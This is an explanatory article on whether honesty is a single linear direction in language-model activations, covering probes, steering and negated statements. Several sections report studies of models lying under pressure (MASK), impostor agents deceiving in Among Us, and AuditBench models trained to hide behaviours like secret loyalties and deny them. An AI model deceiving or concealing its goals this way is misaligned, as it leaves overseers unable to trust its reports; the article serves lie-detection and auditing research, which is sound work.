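# Is honesty a single direction in a language model's activations?

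## How an honesty direction is fitted, and why the data may not single it out

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. As it works, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple formula can detect some properties of the text from them, such as its sentiment or whether it states something true. An honesty direction is meant to capture honesty in the same way. It is a single fixed vector, usually the average activations on honest text minus the average on dishonest text. Researchers use it to detect lies, by measuring how far the model's activations have moved along the vector, and to control the model, by pushing its activations along the vector. Both uses take little compute compared with running a second model as a monitor. They also assume that honesty has one direction and that the data picked out the right one, but fitting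 the vector doesn't test either assumption.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in turn computes an update from that vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) mainly studies LLaMA3-8B. Each activation in that model is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

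Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", which share a subject and template and differ in one word. Vicidomini records the model's activation at the full stop of each sentence. Because that token is the same in both, any difference in activation must come from what the model computed about the words before it. Subtracting the false sentence's activation from the true sentence's cancels most of what the two share, such as the Sun and the grammar. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives a candidate truth direction.

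A linear probe uses such a direction to score an activation *h*. It multiplies each number in *h* by a weight and adds up the products. This score is written *w·h*, where *w* is the vector of weights. If the probe works, the star sentence scores higher than the planet sentence. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but in reverse order. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC partly because it needs no cut-off between "true" and "false", and different fitting methods produce scores with different zero points.

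### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method subtracts the mean activation on false statements, μ⁻, from the mean activation on true statements, μ⁺. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a probe that uses this vector a mass-mean probe. It involves no training and ignores everything about the two sets of activations except their means.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best predict the training labels. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this method can separate the classes better than the mean difference when the class centres don't reliably indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

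The linear discriminant lies in between. It corrects the mean difference using the within-class covariance Σ, which measures how activations vary around their class mean. The result, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within a class. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Real data sets often have fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, and then Σ has no inverse. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) solve this by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ. As λ grows, the direction moves continuously from the linear discriminant toward the mean difference.

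Marks and Tegmark explain why the methods can disagree by considering two features whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth moves a statement along (1, 0) by *t*, which is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Another feature, such as the formality of the wording, moves it along (1, 1) by an amount *f* that varies between statements and is unrelated to truth. Each statement then sits at (*t* + *f*, *f*). Averaging removes *f*, so the mean difference is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves activations. But a probe using that direction returns *t* + *f*, which mixes truth with formality, while a probe using (1, −1) returns *t* alone. A classifier trained only to separate the classes therefore does better on these data by tilting 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

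The mean difference recovers the truth direction here only because average formality is the same for true and false statements. Suppose instead that *f* averages +0.5 among the true statements and −0.5 among the false ones. The mean difference then becomes (3, 1), which mixes truth with formality, and the calculation alone doesn't reveal the mixture.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

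Researchers intervene on a direction *v* in two main ways. The first, addition, replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v* as the model runs, where α sets the strength. Marks and Tegmark scale their directions so that α = 1 changes the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. If the model stores truth along *v*, adding *v* to the activation at the end of "The Sun is a planet." should make the model continue as if the sentence were true.

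Projection removes the component of *h* along *v* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v* / *v·v*)*v*, and leaves every direction at right angles to *v* unchanged. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and editing high-level concepts inside models, uses both addition and projection. Addition tests whether moving *h* along *v* changes the model's behaviour, while projection tests whether the behaviour depends on the component already there.

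### Truth, correctness and honesty

The labels so far have been "true" and "false", but a truth direction is not necessarily an honesty direction. Papers on the subject use at least three kinds of labels.

Whether a statement is true depends on what it says and on the world. "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false no matter who wrote it or why. Marks and Tegmark study only this property. They exclude question answering, because "What country is Paris in? France" is not a statement, and they exclude compliance, such as when a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says Paris is in Egypt.

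Correctness depends on whether a model's answer matches an answer key, whereas honesty depends on whether what the model asserts matches what the model itself represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses *S* for the model's statement, *B* for its belief and *T* for the ground truth. A model is inaccurate when *B* differs from *T*. It lies when *S* differs from *B* and it intends the listener to accept *S*. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" is therefore wrong but honest. If it answered "Canberra" in order to mislead, it would be lying even though its statement was true.

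Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60), so a test of one property cannot substitute for a test of the other. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures can't be used to judge current systems.

Honesty is harder to label because someone has to establish *B*. Ren and colleagues ask the model the same thing several times without pressure and count a belief only where the answers agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true. Reading *B* off a truth direction would assume that the fitted direction is the right one, which is still in question.

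Many studies avoid the problem by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest. *Representation Engineering* takes true statements and tells the model to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other. Bajwa and Poesio build their pairs similarly from 306 true facts. A system prompt describes the model as either an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the same unfinished sentence follows, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They record activations only on that fragment. Because it is identical in both runs, neither its truth nor its wording can explain a difference in activations, but other effects of the prompt can. A model told that it is deceptive may also be playing a villain or following an unusual order, and the mean difference includes those shifts along with any intention to deceive.

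### Why two classes always give one vector

The mass-mean method takes the difference between the mean activations of two classes, so it always returns exactly one vector, which is zero if the means coincide. Logistic regression and the linear discriminant also return one weight vector. When a study uses one of these methods to fit a direction to honest and dishonest text, it therefore gets a single honesty direction whether the model represents honesty in one dimension or in twenty.

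Marks and Tegmark state the same fact in matrix form. For two classes, the matrix of covariances between activations and labels has rank one. Three class means can differ in at most two independent directions, four in at most three, and so on. Seeing a second dimension therefore requires more than one contrast.

Erasure is subject to the same limit. Projecting out the mean difference makes the two class means equal, and Belrose and colleagues proved, as Marks and Tegmark restate, that no linear predictor can then beat a constant guess under the usual (convex) losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE, a standard erasure method built on this theorem, removes at most one direction for any two-class concept, after the space is rescaled so that activations vary equally in every direction. So if a researcher deletes one honesty direction this way and a new linear probe then fails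 on the same data, the failure was guaranteed in advance and is not evidence of how many dimensions the model uses.

Now suppose the data come from two conditions, and the shift from false to true is *a* + *b* in the first and *a* − *b* in the second. The two shifts span two dimensions. Fitting on the first condition alone gives *a* + *b*. An even mixture gives *a*, because *b* cancels, and a mixture with three parts of the first condition to one of the second gives *a* + *b*/2. The fitted direction therefore depends on the mixture even though the model is the same, and no single fit reveals that *b* exists. Fitting each condition separately recovers both vectors, because half the sum of the two fits is *a* and half their difference is *b*.

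Bürger and colleagues report this arrangement for affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini shows in Qwen2.5-1.5B that using only affirmative statements can hide it. On 45 pairs of affirmative statements, a classifier that could use two directions did no better than a single direction (AUROC 0.931 against 0.938). A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked the negated ones almost entirely in reverse. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements. These figures come from a single-author preprint on one small model, but the pattern matches what the algebra predicts.

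Looking at how the individual pair differences scatter, instead of averaging them, partly gets around the limit, but it has not yielded much. Vicidomini found only noise beyond the leading direction in affirmative pairs. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), which studies moral judgement, found one dominant direction in the differences from a single data set, accounting for 7.5% of their variance, followed by a flat tail that reflected the content of the stories. The paper then combined three data sets and obtained three dimensions. However, three data sets supply three vectors, which will span up to three dimensions if they are not exactly aligned, even if the misalignment is only noise or a difference of topic. Adding contrasts therefore makes it possible to find more directions, but does not show that each new one belongs to the concept.

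The format of the sentences also matters. When Vicidomini left off the full stop, so that the last token was the word "star" or "planet", the average advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost one-dimensional, largely because the measurement had picked up which word came last.

### A wrong direction, or too few directions

Underdetermination can mean either that a good honesty direction exists but the fit has found a different vector, or that no single vector would be enough, however good the data.

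Correlated features are the usual cause of a wrong direction. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. A direction fitted to those statements could track truth, likely wording, or a blend of the two, and its accuracy on similar statements would hardly show which. Inserting "not" reverses the correlation, to −0.63, because a statement like "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but likely text.

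Behaviour may not single out one honesty direction either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that the output stays the same if you add to a steering vector any component that has no effect on the later layers. Many different vectors could therefore equally be called "the" direction. In their experiments on truthfulness, two extraction methods gave vectors that were nearly at right angles in one model and pointed partly in opposite directions in another, yet their effects on the output differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The argument is exact only for small changes to the activations, where the model behaves roughly linearly. The experiment is also weaker than it looks, because two vectors that both barely changed the output would also score as equivalent.

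Fitting too few directions is a separate problem, and better-balanced data do not fix it. In the example with *a* and *b*, an even mixture recovers *a*, which may well distinguish true from false correctly in both conditions. But the fit still misses *b*, and if later layers use *b*, pushing the activations along *a* does not change that part of the computation.

Both problems can produce a probe that works on one data set and fails on another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that earlier work drew too strong a conclusion from such failures, because the model may have a general direction that the fit missed. Fitting one direction to all the data sets together, and testing it on held-out examples from each, helps to show whether this happened. If the direction does well on all of them, a general direction exists and the earlier fits missed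 it. Ying and colleagues stress that even then, the model may also have other directions that matter only in particular domains.

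## The view that one direction is enough

The simplest reading of the evidence is that a large enough model computes whether a statement is true, or whether its own answer is honest, and stores the result along one direction that serves every topic. On this view, a probe fails on new text only because it was fitted on poor data. Two kinds of result support this view. Directions fitted on one kind of text can classify very different text, and pushing activations along such a direction changes what the model does. The early results concerned plain statements of fact, and work from 2026 extends them to lies that a model tells when instructed to or to win a game.

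### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Most later papers start from Marks and Tegmark's experiments on LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model represents truth in one way across topics and sentence forms, so they built small data sets that each use one topic and one template but differ widely from each other. One contains statements about which countries cities are in, another about what Spanish words mean, and a third about which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets contain statements with "not" or pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier sets come from earlier papers.

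They also made a control set of 10,000 passages that make no factual claims. Each ends with the word fragment that a LLaMA model ranked either first or hundredth in likelihood. A direction fitted on these passages captures how likely a text is rather than whether it is true.

Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between two prompts to find where the model might store truth. One prompt asked the model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and the other the true statement that Toronto is. They ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single activation with the matching one from the Toronto run, and recorded how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations mattered in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They fitted their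 directions at the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole claim but has not yet formed its reply.

These directions transferred well in the larger models. Trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together), every fitting method Marks and Tegmark tried classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models, even though the two data sets share almost no vocabulary. Transfer was weaker in the 7B model. In plots of the activations, true statements separated from false ones along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13B model, but along a common direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract features, perhaps including truth. If so, a failure to transfer in a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

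Likelihood alone cannot explain the transfer. Directions fitted on the control passages did worse than chance on data sets where the true statements are unlikely text, such as negated ones. (Negation also causes trouble for directions fitted on affirmative statements, which is the main argument for a second dimension.)

A direction can separate true from false statements without the model making any use of it, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened. They showed the model two labelled Spanish translations and a third for it to label. At the end of the third statement they added the truth direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. Let *D* be the probability that the model gives to "TRUE" minus the probability that it gives to "FALSE", averaged over many statements. For false statements pushed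 towards true, the effect is

(*D* for false statements after the push − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

Suppose *D* is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the false ones to 0.59. The gap was 1.4 and the push covered 1.19 of it, so the effect is 0.85. An effect of 0 means the push did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. For pushes from true to false, the two classes swap places in the formula.

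In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction fitted on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Some of that difference may come from how the directions were scaled, since a direction tilted away from the mean difference needs a shorter push to raise its own probe's score by the required amount. The methods were closer in the 70B model, where mass-mean scored 0.81 and 0.95 and logistic regression scored 0.61 and 1.00.

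These are strong results for the one-direction view, because the direction almost reversed the model's labels on Spanish sentences even though none were used to fit it. But the control, a mass-mean direction fitted on likely and unlikely passages, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish data, which may be the reason, but they leave the question open. Similarly, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" set made the probe more accurate on Spanish but cut its false-to-true effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. A large effect on the model's labels is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth in particular.

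### Why training might produce a truth direction

Language models learn by predicting the next token, and nobody tells them which sentences are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a truth direction could form anyway because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than an encyclopaedia to state that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the next claim better if it tracks whether the preceding ones were true.

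They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were false. In pairs of events from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. This support is indirect because the labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event.

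The main evidence comes from a small artificial world. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can predict the last token better if it infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct or random. When there are many possible attributes, the reduction in loss approaches the entropy of that hidden fact, −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), which is largest, at one bit, when ρ is one half.

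Ravfogel and colleagues traced how a one-layer transformer computes the hidden fact. After memorising the pairs, the layer adds the attribute it has learned for the subject and subtracts the attribute in the input. It does the same in reverse, using the attribute to predict the subject. The four terms cancel if the pair is correct, but all remain if it is wrong. If each term has length 1 and they are at right angles to each other, a wrong pair leaves a vector of squared length 4.

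The model then rescales its whole activation to a fixed length, a standard step called layer normalisation. After a correct pair, the other parts of the activation are smaller, so the part that predicts the next attribute takes up more of that length and the model becomes more confident. The rescaling also makes correct and incorrect pairs linearly separable. A linear probe applied before this step did no better than guessing.

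In a version where the model learned all its weights and 99% of examples were true, it memorised the pairs within about 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Small multi-layer transformers trained on ordinary English sentences went through the same two phases.

The pretrained model Llama-3-8B behaved in line with the theory. It assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding a mass-mean truth direction generally raised the probability after false sentences.

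The theory explains why a model would benefit from tracking truth and why a linear probe could detect the result. It is less helpful for deciding whether one direction covers every topic, because the artificial data contain only one hidden fact for the model to track. The English-language runs used one relation at a time, such as where a person works, and Ravfogel and colleagues leave transfer between relations to later work. They also describe their mechanism as probably one of several that could produce a truth direction.

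### Choosing answers with one direction

A truth direction would be useful if it could pick out correct answers that the model fails to give. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, test this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They take fifty multiple-choice questions and record the activation at the end of each candidate answer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. For each question, they subtract the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, and they average these differences over the fifty questions to get the direction. They then answer a new question without having the model generate text, by projecting each candidate's activation onto this direction and choosing the candidate with the highest value.

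A model's answer to a multiple-choice question is usually taken to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Choosing answers with the direction was more accurate than this method in every model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy rose from 44.4% to 66.5% for Gemma-2-2B and from about 46% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were larger on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B went from 28.7% to 80.4% there, using a direction fitted on fifty TruthfulQA questions, though that direction might partly reflect the cautious style of the benchmark's correct answers. Logistic regression on the same examples came within about two percentage points of the averaged direction, so the result doesn't depend much on the fitting method.

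The choice of contrast mattered far more. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activation for a question with no answer, instead of those for wrong answers, the resulting direction was more consistent across questions but nearly useless. Gemma-2-2B fell to 27.6% with it, because the direction mostly captured whether any answer was present. Consistency across questions therefore did not show that the direction captured the intended property.

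The title supports the one-direction view more strongly than the results do. Directions fitted separately on ARC, school biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to each other in most of the models. The largest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for right angles) was 0.31. The ARC direction helped on biology and, in the smaller models tested, on world history. But it added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, where a direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself added 38 or more. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible end to a passage, it lowered the score by 11 to 27 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that no single correctness direction works for every task. Their evidence supports a weaker version of the one-direction view, that within one type of question a single, easily computed direction recovers a good deal of information about correctness that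 the model's own probabilities miss.

The direction still has limits. It detected single wrong answers to ARC questions with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities. Using it to choose among the model's own free-form answers to trivia questions lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 35.3%.

### One honesty vector in Llama-3.3-70B

None of these experiments involves a model that says something it represents as false. The best evidence that one direction can be enough for honesty comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They fitted one vector on a narrow kind of lie and tested it on several other kinds, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

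The fit used fifty scenarios in which the model has made a mistake and the person affected asks about it. In one, the model reviewed some code and missed a security hole. Each scenario has two system prompts that state the mistake and differ only in their final instruction, which is either to report it truthfully or to deflect. The model wrote its own answer under each prompt, and Herbster and colleagues averaged its activations over the words of that answer.

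They fitted the direction with logistic regression, not by taking the difference of means. In Llama the two methods gave similar vectors (an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers). Logistic regression also supplies a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, which Herbster and colleagues needed for two of their three steering rules:

- The fixed rule adds the same multiple of the vector to every token.
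- The target rule acts only on tokens that fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, and moves each of them to one set position on the honest side.
- The mirror rule acts on the same tokens but reflects each across the boundary, so that a token far on the dishonest side moves a long way and one close to the boundary hardly moves.

Suppose the boundary is at 0 along the direction, with honest tokens on the positive side, and three tokens sit at −2, −0.1 and 2. A fixed push of 4 moves them to 2, 3.9 and 6. The other two rules leave the third token at 2 because it is already honest. A target of 3 moves the first two tokens to 3, and a plain reflection moves them to 2 and 0.1.

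The strengths that worked best were much greater than in this example. The fixed rule used four times the distance between the average honest and dishonest answers. The mirror rule moved tokens seven times as far past the boundary as they had started before it. The target rule set its target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. That standard deviation comes from whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still well outside the range of the honest answers in the training data.

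Herbster and colleagues tried steering at every layer and at several strengths on 112 new scenarios, and another language model scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 93 when told to be honest and 24 when told to deflect. Steering at layer 26 raised the score of 24 to between 62 and 77, depending on the rule. These scores are somewhat inflated because they were also used to choose the layer and strength. The same settings were then used on MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs. The table also gives results for a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that shows how much steering reduces general ability.

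| Steering rule | Llama: honesty score, told to deflect | Llama: MASK | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: honesty score, told to deflect | Qwen: MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 31 | 63.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% | 80 | 78.8% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% | 66 | 78.4% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% | 54 | 76.0% |

A vector fitted on confessing mistakes cut Llama's dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%. The reduction was largest when the task called for contradicting facts that the model knew or that the prompt had supplied, and smaller for questions about statistics.

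The next test was Among Us, a game in which language-model agents play crewmates and hidden impostors, and the impostors lie to win. Steering only the two impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% under the target rule and to 80% under the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues say that neither rule causes a measurable loss of ability, so the change must come from honesty rather than worse play. But in their own results, the target rule lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points. The mirror rule lowered it by only about 3, so the 80% win rate is the more reliable result.

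Herbster and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% under the target rule and 74.6% under the mirror rule. The fine-tuning also raised the overall rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, which the vector reduced only to between 20% and 25%. Herbster and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The result doesn't establish this, because the old vector could still work if it overlapped only partly with the new direction.

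There is some doubt about what the vector represents. The scores in the table come from steering every token, including those of the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama was writing, its honesty score rose from 24 to at most about 40. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins. If so, much of the effect might come from changing how the model processes an instruction to deceive. The same may be true for MASK and Among Us, whose prompts also give the model a reason to lie.

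*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. Its 56 models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. The prompt does not tell them to conceal anything. A second model, the investigator, questions each one and makes up to ten guesses about its behaviour. Herbster and colleagues report that, on the half of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the investigator succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with their steering vector and 42% to 44% of the time without steering.

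That half is easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues reached 87% and 83% on its two groups without using the target's activations, by having another model write many opening passages for the target to continue. So honesty steering roughly matches the best prompting tool on these models. Nobody has reported how the new vector performs on the harder half.

### The cost to other abilities

The loss on MMLU shows that a low position along the vector is not enough to mark a text as dishonest. On Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions and requests fall near the boundary or on its dishonest side. The target rule therefore treats harmless text as dishonest and moves its activations a long way. The mirror rule does less damage because it barely moves tokens near the boundary. The boundary separates owning up to a mistake from covering it up, and text that does neither can land on either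 side.

In Qwen, ordinary text did not cause this problem, and the target rule lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. But the two fitting methods gave less similar directions there (an average cosine similarity of 0.80), and the best layer was halfway through the model instead of a third of the way. Anyone using the method on a new model has to search for the best layer again. In five-turn conversations, all three rules kept the model honest, though the fixed rule made it repeat itself most.

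### Earlier reports of weak steering

These results are much better than those of Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2025 tested ways to get honest answers from a range of dishonest models. According to Herbster and colleagues, that work found that steering had only a weak effect on honesty and that fine-tuning worked better. They compare its 15% cut in dishonest answers with their own 60% cut on MASK. They attribute most of the difference to the quality of the data used to build the vector and the layer where they apply it.

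Their own search supports the second explanation. Honesty scores peaked sharply around layer 26, so a vector applied elsewhere in the same model could look weak. The evidence about data is less direct. Sheshadri and colleagues had also given their investigator an honesty vector. They fitted it on pairs of honest and dishonest responses, following Wang and colleagues, and added it to every token at layer 40. This lowered the investigator's success rate across all 56 models from 35.5% to 22.3%. Herbster and colleagues used a different vector in the same base model and roughly doubled the success rate on the models they tried. But they changed the data, the layer and the steering rule at once, so the comparison cannot show how much the data contributed.

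If the reply is right, it helps defend the one-direction view against the objection that honesty steering doesn't work. But it also makes the fitted direction look less like a fixed property of the model, because two teams compared honest with dishonest responses in Llama-3.3-70B and got one vector that helps an auditor and another that hinders one.

### One vector can move several dimensions

Herbster and colleagues say that a single vector may not be enough for some threats, and cite evidence that different kinds of non-compliance have distinct directions. Their results are compatible with this, because adding one vector can change several dimensions at once. Suppose a model uses one direction, *d*₁, when it denies a fact and another, *d*₂, when it hides a mistake. A data set with both kinds of lie could give the vector *d*₁ + *d*₂. Adding this vector would push the model towards honesty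 in both cases, so both benchmarks would improve, as they would if honesty had one dimension.

A strong push can work even when the overlap is small. If a vector's cosine similarity with the direction that matters is only 0.2, a push of length 5 along it moves the activation by 1 in the useful direction and by about 4.9 at right angles to it. The model may become more honest while the sideways movement disturbs whatever else those activations represent. One would expect such a vector to reduce general ability at high strengths, although the misplaced boundary is another explanation for the loss on Llama.

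Moderate steering along the fitted vector worked against denying facts, bluffing in a game and concealing a trained habit, which suggests that all three share some component with the confession of mistakes, at least in this model. If they had all used directions at right angles to the vector, the steering should have done little for any of them. To show that they share a single dimension, researchers would have to fit a direction to each kind of lie separately and find that the vectors agree. Armstrong and colleagues made that comparison for correct answers and found that most of their vectors were nearly at right angles. Herbster and colleagues fitted honesty on only one kind of lie.

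## The view that truth needs two directions

Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth and changes little else. A direction that captures truth should work as well on "The city of Paris is not in Japan" as on "The city of Paris is in France". Directions fitted only on affirmative sentences often fail this test, and some rank negated sentences almost exactly backwards. Bürger and colleagues explain the failure by adding a second direction, along which negation reverses the positions of true and false sentences. Their account fits simple statements of fact well, but later work disputes how much of it holds at other layers.

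### Probes that fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a truth detector on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, which feeds the activation at the end of a statement into a small neural network instead of projecting it onto one direction. The training statements covered topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and very few of them contained a negation. On topics left out of training, the detector correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, and 72% to 77% of statements about companies.

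Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on the scientific facts and to between 43% and 56% on the companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the facts they were testing. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. When they swapped the two topics, it was between 57% and 63%. They concluded that the detector had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences but not in general.

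That left several explanations open: the model might not represent truth at all, it might have a general truth direction that the detector missed, or it might have separate directions for affirmative and negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark weakened the first explanation by showing that linear probes trained on affirmative and negated statements together transferred to other topics. Probes trained only on affirmative statements did not transfer to negated ones. But a probe that works on both kinds of sentence doesn't show whether the model uses one direction or two.

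### A model with two truth directions

Bürger and colleagues started with six sets of 164 to 1,496 affirmative statements each. The sets cover the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, the symbols of elements, the classes of animals, the home countries of inventors and various scientific facts. The researchers negated every statement with "not". They also joined statements on the same topic with "and" or "or", and translated some of the affirmative and negated statements into German.

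They ran each statement through LLaMA3-8B and recorded the activation at its last token in layer 12. They chose that layer because true and false statements differ most there, relative to the variation within each class. They then approximated each activation as

*a* = μ + τt_G + τ*p*t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the set that the statement comes from, so it accounts for the topic and the presence of "not". The truth value τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. Under this model, four statements about Paris have the following positions.

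| Statement | τ | *p* | τ*p* | Position relative to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

Going from false to true therefore moves the activation of an affirmative statement by 2(t_G + t_P) and that of a negated one by 2(t_G − t_P). A direction fitted on affirmative statements alone combines the two vectors, and its t_P part opposes its t_G part on negated statements.

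Bürger and colleagues find t_G and t_P by least squares, choosing the two vectors that minimise the summed squared distance between the real activations and the approximated ones. Let *d*_A be the mean activation for true affirmative statements minus the mean for false ones, averaged over topics, and let *d*_N be the same difference for negated statements. With equal numbers of statements of each kind, t_G is (*d*_A + *d*_N)/4 and t_P is (*d*_A − *d*_N)/4.

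This fit returns a nonzero t_P whenever the two differences are not identical, even if they differ only by noise. Bürger and colleagues therefore fitted both vectors on five topics and tested them on the sixth. On the new topic, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The AUROC for t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, a pattern that noise would not have produced on a new topic.

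### How the training mixture changes the fitted direction

The model also predicts how the mass-mean direction changes when a data set mixes the two kinds of statement. Suppose a share *q* of the statements is affirmative, among the true and the false alike. For true statements, τ*p* is +1 in a share *q* of cases and −1 in the rest, so it averages *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. For false statements it averages −(2*q* − 1). The class means are then

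μ⁺ = μ + t_G + (2*q* − 1)t_P

μ⁻ = μ − t_G − (2*q* − 1)t_P

and the mass-mean direction is

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = 2t_G + 2(2*q* − 1)t_P

In a simple example, t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5. If all the training statements are affirmative, *q* is 1 and the fitted direction is 2t_G + 2t_P, which points the same way as t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the shift from false to true is 2(t_G − t_P). Measured along t_G + t_P, this shift is 2(1² − 1.5²), or −2.5, so true negated statements score 2.5 lower on average than false ones, whereas true affirmative statements score 6.5 higher than false ones.

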